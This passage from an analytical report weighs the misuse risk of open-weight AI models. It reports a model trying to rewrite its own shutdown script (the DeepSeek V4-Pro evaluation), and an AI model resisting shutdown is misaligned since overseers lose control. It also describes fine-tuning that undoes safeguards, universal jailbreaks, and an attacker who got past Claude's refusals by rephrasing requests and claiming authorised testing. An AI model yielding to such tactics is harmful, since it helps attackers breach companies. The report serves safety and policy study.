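If refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, a sturdier safeguard would target the knowledge itself. Researchers have tried to remove it after training, which they call unlearning, and to keep it out of the training text.

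O'Brien and colleagues tested both approaches on models with 6.9 billion parameters. For unlearning they used circuit breaking, the most tamper-resistant method available according to an earlier comparison. It trains a model so that harmful topics scramble its internal activity, while harmless topics leave that activity unchanged. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and train the model to resist.

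Circuit breaking worked well as long as nobody altered the model, suppressing the knowledge about as well as data filtering did and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Because that text contained nothing about weapons, the knowledge must still have been in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undid earlier tamper-resistant techniques within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, based on a small batch of text. One well-known technique, TAR, also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

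To test data filtering, the team trained new models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. In one version, a small AI model then screened the rest. In the strictest version, the team threw out everything the search had caught, between 8% and 9% of all documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

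O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in other subjects.

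Researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had broken another defence, made no difference.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard on open weights, but O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good training text would be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise. That would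 deter an amateur working alone, but it is less of an obstacle for a government or a group that already has a trained biologist. Once anyone had restored the knowledge, they could share the retrained model.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, because they thought a confidently wrong model would be even harder to correct. This failed, and training on the invented documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

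### What filtering cannot cover

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, so the two methods work better together. But fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence the team tested.

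They add that a model that has to look everything up may not help an attacker much, since the attacker could have done the same search. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project, where a capable model could find dozens of papers, identify which ones conflict and diagnose a failed experiment.

Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. Other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, which a developer can find and delete, while a model doesn't need any particular document to learn to be rude or go along with a bad request.

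Hacking skills are probably even harder to filter out. Attackers find flaws in programs with the same skills programmers use to fix them, and a model learns these skills from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. A developer could exclude collections of finished attack tools from the training data, but a model good enough at programming to be useful would still have most of the skills needed to attack software. Filtering therefore offers the least protection against hacking, the area where open-weight models have clearly reached dangerous levels.

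The biology result also may not hold for larger models. The models in the study were weak even for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered version got just over half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. The largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many parameters. A much more capable model might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, or learn them from far less text. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work.

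Even a method that worked at full size would protect only the models whose developers used it. Several developers have mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### Judging a model by what it can become

If people can alter a model after its release, testing only the original reveals little about the risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, then measured how dangerous it had become.

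Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. They compared both versions with other open-weight and closed models.

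Both altered versions of gpt-oss were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level of dangerous ability at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

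This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it is designed on the assumption that refusals will be removed. OpenAI also has some of the best training methods in the world, so in August 2025 few outsiders could have made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. But the company was judging its own product, and the test describes what was possible at the time. The weights stay available as training methods improve and people build better software around old models, so the worst harm someone can do with gpt-oss may grow each year.

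OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release because, in worst-case testing, the model was too weak to do serious harm even after malicious fine-tuning. That result is not evidence that safeguards on open weights hold, and stronger models can't pass for the same reason. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without any malicious fine-tuning, so a worst-case test could only have made it look more dangerous. By OpenAI's standard, Z.ai probably should not have released it.

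Outside testers have not yet filled this gap. CAISI left refusal training in place when it measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they show only what someone can achieve by prompting. AISI did not try to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities either. The published scores therefore describe these models roughly as released, and a determined attacker could get more out of the models.

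### Closed models' safeguards fail too

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that safeguards on closed models fail too. Far.ai, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request, so a single one gives access to most of what a model can do. If criminals can get the same help from Gemini, it may seem unfair to single out models that anyone can download.

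The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards. Suppose a company takes two weeks to fix each jailbreak and attackers then need six weeks to find another. The model is open to misuse a quarter of the time. Once somebody has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and shared the result, that modified model is open to misuse all the time. Releasing a new model with better safeguards doesn't change that, because attackers can keep using the old one.

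This advantage depends on the company fixing jailbreaks. If attackers find new ones faster than the company fixes old ones, the closed model can be jailbroken nearly all the time. Far.ai's tests of Grok and Gemini found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which suggests that both models may have been close to that point at the time. A badly defended closed model can be almost as easy to misuse as an open-weight one, at least until its developer strengthens the defenses.

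Fixing safeguards after they fail also matters more for some harms than for others. If a closed model gives someone the missing step in making a toxin, that person still has the answer after the developer fixes the jailbreak, so only a safeguard that worked the first time would have helped. Breaking into a company's network usually takes many requests over hours or days, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. An attacker therefore gains a lot by moving from a closed model to a private copy of an open-weight one. The gain is smaller for someone seeking a short piece of dangerous information.

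## How offensive capability reaches people who ignore safeguards

The third premise is that people who intend harm obtain open-weight models and use them. Obtaining one is easy, because the weights are free and a single criminal can afford to run a capable model. Documenting what people do with it is harder. British officials name cheap open models as one reason for a rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026. But the attackers whose records investigators have read mostly used closed models.

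### Routes to a capable model

Downloading a model directly is free, but running it takes some technical skill and a machine with enough memory. Nobody else can monitor the user's copy or switch it off. The licence is rarely an obstacle. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model.

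Someone without the hardware can rent the same model from a hosting company and pay per request, usually less than a comparable closed model costs. This takes hardly any skill, though a careful criminal may worry about the host's records. Under the name Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 Flash became popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own.

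The jyn.dev blog essay *a year to fix security* (September 2026) points to a free public copy of GLM-5.3 Flash with the refusals already removed.

Criminals can also buy or steal access to closed models. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists "illegal API resellers" among attackers' sources of AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked several victims using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software and bill its use to that customer. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models with the strongest hacking skills, but an attacker could get around that check with a login stolen from a registered organisation. The developer's filters and monitoring still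 apply to stolen accounts, but a ban stops only one account, and the attacker may have others.

Stealing the weights of a closed model is the hardest route. Zhang describes five levels of attacker that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses to assess this risk, ranging from amateurs through skilled individuals, crime syndicates and company insiders to the strongest state agencies on their highest-priority operations. RAND defines a skilled individual as having a few weeks, up to $10,000 and a personal computer, which is unlikely to be enough to steal the weights from a well-defended AI company.

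A thief who publishes or sells a closed model's weights turns it into an open-weight model for everyone else. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the people who would gain most from AI help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to pose much of a threat to the company's model weights, because they lack the resources. That is reasonable about the theft itself, but these people could still get the weights from the thief. If the developer had never released the model, the theft would also eliminate the lag between closed and open-weight models.

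### What it costs to run a model

A model's weights normally have to fit in memory before it can run at a useful speed. The memory they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store parameters in 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter and usually makes the model only slightly less capable. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters then needs 1.4 terabytes, and GLM-5.3 Flash needs 160 gigabytes.

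Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten would hold the larger model but leave almost no room for the text it is processing, so an operator would probably rent two standard servers with eight chips each. Two chips are enough for GLM-5.3 Flash. Rental prices vary by provider and from month to month. The table assumes $3 an hour for each chip, and its totals are proportional to that rate.

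| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | Chips rented | Cost per hour | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 terabytes | 16 | $48 | $1,152 | $34,560 |
| 320 billion parameters | 160 gigabytes | 2 | $6 | $144 | $4,320 |

At these rates, RAND's skilled individual could run the larger model for almost nine days on the full $10,000, or GLM-5.3 Flash for more than two months. A criminal group with income from earlier attacks could pay about $420,000 to run the larger model all year. One set of chips can also process many requests at once, so the cost per target falls as the group attacks more targets.

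Buying hardware may be cheaper for someone who plans to use it constantly. jyn.dev puts the price of a machine that can run GLM-5.3 Flash at $5,000 to $15,000, or one to three and a half months of the rent above, though a home machine would probably be slower. The published tests of hacking ability used the full GLM-5.3, and the smaller model may be less capable, so the evidence doesn't fully support the essay's conclusion that anyone with some savings can now run cyberattacks in a loop with negligible human involvement.

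The largest home graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, a fifth the size of GLM-5.3 Flash. But small models improve quickly. Epoch AI estimated that they trail the frontier by a year in general ability. If they trail by no more than that in hacking, a hobbyist could run a model as capable of hacking as Claude Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027.

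The cost of a finished attack matters more to an attacker than the cost of an hour of computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured the cost of a finished attack for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these corrections and had it work out how to attack people still using the old version. It built a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

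According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian site for Linux users, GLM 5.3's attack worked on all six Firefox releases that the researchers tried. Each one took the model between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000. The fixes alone weren't enough to escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so each time the model also found and used an undisclosed flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October.

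The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, a better-defended browser, after the researchers had spent around $100,000, so the $1,000 figure for Firefox can't be assumed to hold for other targets. However, AISI's July cost comparison showed that the cost of a given level of hacking is falling.

### Which attackers gain most

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and time matter because an attacker who has both can make do with an unreliable model. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With the same model, someone who gives up after five attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding, while a group that makes thirty has a 96% chance.

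A developer therefore has to decide which attacker it is worried about before it can say whether a model is safe to release. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers, some of which described the attacker in detail. Magic, an American start-up, imagined one with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million in computing. Other companies wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining what they meant. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of the kind, although, unlike closed developers, they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

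Novices probably gain the most from AI in general, because it supplies skills they don't have, but they don't need an open-weight model for this. A novice will find it easier to use a closed or hosted model than to run one on a rented server, and will benefit from a private copy mainly when other models refuse to help.

Experienced hackers can get more out of open weights. In June 2026, Uren judged in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers could not yet use an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that such models were already speeding up experts' work. That limit was weakening by September, when Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

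Criminal groups seem likely to gain the most from open weights. They have enough skill to set up a model and enough money to run it. They also attack many victims, so account bans repeatedly disrupt their use of hosted models, and running a private copy avoids those bans.

States can afford to build their own tools. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. States mostly gain secrecy from open-weight models. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer, and broke into a small number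 of its targets. If it had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have been monitoring how it used the model.

These categories of attacker have become harder to tell apart from the outside, because a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence of a large, skilled team. Anthropic found that the hacker with stolen keys, several criminals working for money and a state spy had each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

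### One attacker and fourteen companies

The most detailed record of a low-skilled attacker using AI comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers. In 2026, someone broke into a server belonging to a friend of the group and used it to attack other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's working files before cleaning up the server. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent program, and documented break-ins to at least 14 companies.

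Both programs used closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the frontier when OALABS published its findings. Claude did almost all the hacking. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often typed instructions as vague as "recon this" (look over a target), and Claude found the exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data.

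He was careless about his own security. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, education and location, and later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his machines. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa. The logs contain no confirmation that he made money.

Claude's safeguards recorded only nine policy violations and Codex's only one, in more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. When a model objected, he repeated the request in milder words and insisted that he had permission. Most of the objections came late, when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling access.

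The OALABS researchers ran into the same safeguards, setting off several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs. A criminal and a paid tester can make identical requests, and the difference is whether the target's owner has agreed. The researchers therefore oppose broader refusals, which they think would hurt defenders more than attackers.

Monitoring accounts would not easily have identified him either, because the Claude installation was stolen from a software developer who used it to design websites. The logs show that an intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February and, two weeks later, copied the whole installation to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker had other stolen installations stored, so losing one account might not have hindered him much.

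This case supports the claim that offensive capability is spreading to people who could not have managed such attacks alone. It also counts against blaming open weights for that spread, since none of the break-ins depended on an open-weight model. The case supports the third premise only if an open-weight model would have done just as well. OALABS Research thought that Moonshot's Kimi could probably have repeated the attacks, and Uren wrote that the attacker could easily have managed with Qwen 3.6, an Alibaba model, on his own machine. Neither tested this, but their view is plausible because GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network by July.

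### What investigators saw in 2026

Other evidence from the first eight months of the year also suggests that hackers mostly use closed models. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI, mostly closed models, to write attack software and find exploitable flaws. In August, according to Axios, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

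On 22 September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had still not risen comparably.

That changed during the autumn. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise since September, with incidents in several sectors. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which give an AI model hacking tools and let it choose each step based on the results of the last. A framework doesn't have to include a model, so an attacker can combine it with an open-weight model or a closed one.

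ARTEX, a free tool for testing an organisation's defences that came out in July, drew the most attention of these frameworks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people began abusing it within weeks. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed it on 8 October, but copies already existed elsewhere. A search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Withdrawing the file did little once people had copied it, and the same is true of model weights.

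The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human ones but not novel. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The improvement came from doing familiar things thoroughly. Martin reports that an exposed password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The frameworks also make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until someone designs a quieter one.

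On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) gave a similar account of campaigns since at least October. A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, and the FBI is describing ordinary tools such as ARTEX. The attackers mapped organisations' websites, probed login pages and tried common passwords on many accounts. They then combined several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. The FBI named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US government's cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure.

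The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, announced a "significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), this was the Zero Energy result, a laboratory test of OpenAI's closed models.

These sources differ in how far they connect attacks to open-weight models.

| Source | Evidence | What it attributes to open-weight models |
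|---|---|---|
| OALABS Research, June | One attacker's files | Nothing, though the researchers think Kimi could have done the same |
| Cisco Talos, August | Exposed logs from many hackers | A minority of the use, at most |
| Dream, August | One attack on Taiwan's government | Unclear, since an open-source agent can run on a closed model |
| Anthropic, September | Misuse of its own models | Nothing, since its models are closed |
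| NCSC, November | Incidents in several sectors | Part of the fall in attackers' costs, alongside resold access |
| FBI, December | Reports from victims and its own investigations | Nothing specific; its technical description names ARTEX but no model |
| NCSC, December | A test of two closed models | Nothing |

Only the NCSC's November finding directly supports the third premise, and it doesn't give the share of attacks that involved open-weight models. The timing is consistent with the premise, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and the rise began in September. But the ARTEX framework came out in July and could account for much of the rise, whichever model people used with it.

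Stronger evidence is lacking partly because investigators can see only some of the misuse. An AI company sees only the misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A victim sees incoming traffic, which may contain the word "artex" but doesn't necessarily reveal which model is choosing the next step. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* relies on records left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it was bound to find mostly closed models.

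The premise is therefore probably true, but nobody has measured how much of the misuse it accounts for. The best evidence would come from attackers' own machines. OALABS could read the agents' full logs because they were stored on the server where the agents ran, and an agent that uses an open-weight model can leave the same kind of record. If investigators recover a few dozen machines from the autumn attacks and find records of only closed models, that will be strong evidence against the premise.

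## What one more release adds to the risk

The fourth premise is that open-weight models add to what people who intend harm could already do. A model can be popular with criminals and still add little, if they could have done as much harm without it. For hacking, the premise probably became true in the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.3 began building exploits that earlier open-weight models could not. For biological weapons, the evidence is much weaker. How much a model adds also depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the last open-weight one, a series of releases that each look harmless can greatly raise the total risk.

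### Harm with the release and without it

Marginal risk is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all the harms. Suppose that without a new model, criminals would carry out 200 successful attacks next year, each causing $1 million in damage, and that with it they would carry out 230. The marginal risk is the difference, which is 30 attacks, or $30 million a year. Investigators might find that the criminals used the model in 150 of the 230 attacks, but 120 of those would have happened anyway. The marginal risk can be negative if defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do.

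Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to estimate at least one. In their 2024 paper on open models, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for doing this. GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published security fixes into working exploits against Firefox, and that case illustrates each step.

1. Identify the threat. Here, a criminal attacks people who have not yet installed the latest Firefox update.
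2. Estimate the existing risk. Skilled people could already study a fix and work out how to attack the old version.
3. Describe the existing defences. Firefox normally updates itself, which leaves attackers little time.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 for each exploit.
5. Ask how easily defenders could meet the new risk. Mozilla could deliver updates faster, and it has fixed the undisclosed flaw that the attacks also needed.
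6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The same approach failed against Chrome, so the result may not extend to other software.

Step 4 is incomplete until someone compares the $1,000 with what the same criminal would have paid an expert, or achieved with an older model. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons of this kind, a weakness Kapoor and colleagues had also found in earlier research on misuse. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, but considerably to the risk of faked sexual images.

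The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, used the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). President Biden had asked whether the government should restrict open weights. The report compared their risks with those of closed models and older technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government gather and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks became serious enough. It also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

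President Trump revoked the order behind that work in January 2025, but much of the evidence NTIA wanted has since become available. In hacking, an open-weight model can now carry out multi-stage attacks that no publicly tested model, open or closed, could manage at the end of 2025. In biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Open-weight models have since caught up with the leading models of 2025 in general ability. They may therefore pose the same danger without the added safeguards, though general ability is only indirect evidence of that.

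### Which baseline to use

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline, meaning what people could have used without it. The table compares GLM-5.3's hacking ability with four common baselines.

| Baseline | What attackers had without GLM-5.3 | What GLM-5.3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier open-weight models | Kimi K3, which made partial progress on exploits but did not reach code execution in testing | Complete exploits on a private machine |
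| Closed models | Stronger models with filters and account bans, some of them open only to selected users | Freedom from filters and bans, but little new ability |
| Search engines and public tools | Descriptions of known flaws and ready-made attack programs | A model that does most of the work |
| Human experts | People who can write better exploits but are scarce and expensive | Lower prices and more attempts |

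The marginal risk of a release is the sum of what each attacker gains over the best alternative that attacker could really have obtained. This baseline is more useful than a search engine, which a critic who wants to stop the release will be tempted to choose, or a human expert, which a developer who wants to go ahead will prefer. Claude Mythos Preview could build the same kind of exploit months before GLM-5.3, but most criminals had no access to it, so its existence does little to show that GLM-5.3 was harmless. An intelligence agency with its own exploit writers gains much less from GLM-5.3 than a small criminal group does.

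Comparisons with human experts also have to include price and volume. Britain's NCSC judged that the AI tools in the autumn attacks gave attackers nothing they could not already get, yet the number of attacks rose markedly. An attacker who can try many more targets does more damage, even without becoming more skilled.

Closed models are an awkward baseline for measuring the risk a release adds, because their developers can repair safeguards. Releasing an open-weight model may add no risk while an equally capable closed model is easy to jailbreak, but the closed model's developer could fix that within weeks. A fair comparison has to cover the whole period in which people will use the weights.

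Developers can also argue that a rival will soon publish something similar. If a rival would release equal weights three months later anyway, the model in the earlier example adds only $7.5 million in harm, a quarter of its $30 million annual total. The rival can make the same argument. Each company then counts only a few months of harm against its own release, although the harm would not have begun if both had held back.

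OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 partly because existing open-weight models were already about as capable in biology. That was a reasonable argument for one release, but it would be a poor one for a long series of releases.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer may release a model that adds up to 5% to the risk of the strongest existing open-weight model. If each release uses the full allowance, then:

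risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

The risk is 5% higher after one release, 22% higher after four and 80% higher after twelve, even though every developer has followed the rule. If they had all compared their models with the starting point, the total increase would have stayed within 5%.

Twelve steps may not take long when several companies compete. The best open-weight model for hacking changed twice in the summer of 2026, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. At that pace, twelve steps would take less than two years, and those two steps were probably larger than 5%. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

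The developer of the twelfth model can reply that its release changes little. Attackers already have the eleventh model, and the 71% increase from the first eleven releases will remain whether or not the twelfth is released. Holding it back would avoid a small harm but give up all its benefits. This is a good reason not to blame the latest developer for the whole problem.

But every earlier developer could have said the same, and a society that could live with the original risk might not be able to live with 80% more. Marginal risk measures what one decision changes, not how much total risk is acceptable, so a limit on the total has to be set separately. Similarly, regulators who allow each factory along a river a small discharge also need a limit for the whole river.

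The 80% figure applies only if defences stay the same. If defenders reduced expected harm by 5% between each release and the next, the risk after twelve releases would be about 3% lower than at the start.

It also assumes that harm rises smoothly with test scores, which may not be true. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight points on ExploitBench without completing a single exploit. Another gain of that size might produce a model that completes several, which would be far more useful to a criminal.

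### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a release policy based on comparisons of this kind. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but stated for the first time when it would withhold them. By the next day it had removed the document from its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that social media users had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow the policy.

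DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models available through an API, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. This comparison gives one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
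| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes mitigations that still work after release (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). If the remaining risk is too high at any level, the company can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

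DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each of four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying powerful decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that overall benchmark rank does not decide the level. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre at most things may still be exceptionally good at hacking.

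Every model DeepSeek plans to release must also be tested without the filters on its hosted service. Those filters can make a large difference. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, recently evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the company's request. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

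Testing a model without the filters shows how it behaves as downloaded, but not what it can do after an attacker has trained away its refusals. OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss, but published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no equivalent test. If DeepSeek doesn't run one, it could underestimate the harm its models make possible, especially in biology, where refusals may hide much of a model's knowledge.

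The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, but does not have to. The company keeps its safety evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases. But it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the margin was large enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep voluntary commitments like this one when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

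### Whether L1 lets risk drift upward

The 5% steps in the earlier example would not qualify as L1, because each sets a new record and an L1 model must be weaker than the best open-weight model. Each step would count as L2 or L3 and require red-line analysis. Red lines describe outcomes that are unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. They could in principle stop the series, but in practice that depends on how the committee interprets them. 程 reports that DeepSeek must also record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model to risk.

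But the levels shift as other models improve. If DeepSeek had adopted the policy a year earlier and built a model exactly as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, that model would have been L3 for hacking in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By May, closed models had moved ahead but no open-weight model had caught up, so it would have been L2. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3 in the summer, DeepSeek's model would have been L1. It would have gone from the strictest level to the most lenient in about six months without becoming any less dangerous.

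As the developer argued earlier, releasing the model in August would have added little to what attackers could already do with Kimi K3. But the policy binds only DeepSeek, so whenever a less careful company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's L1 ceiling rises too. L1 does not require anyone to ask whether the total risk has become too high.

A small model that is weaker than the best open-weight model may still add to the harm because more people can afford to run it. At the rental prices assumed earlier, an attacker could run GLM-5.3 Flash for eight times as long as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on the same budget. A similarly cheap model from DeepSeek could be L1 even if it led to more attacks. 程 describes the L1 test as a comparison of risk, which could take price into account, but Yicai Global describes it as a comparison of capability, which would not.

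Testing errors leave another gap, because a model that is truly 5% better than its strongest open-weight rival may score slightly worse on a particular set of tests. DeepSeek has published no margin of error for such cases, but it could close the gap by treating every near tie as L2.

### Exposure and what a society can absorb

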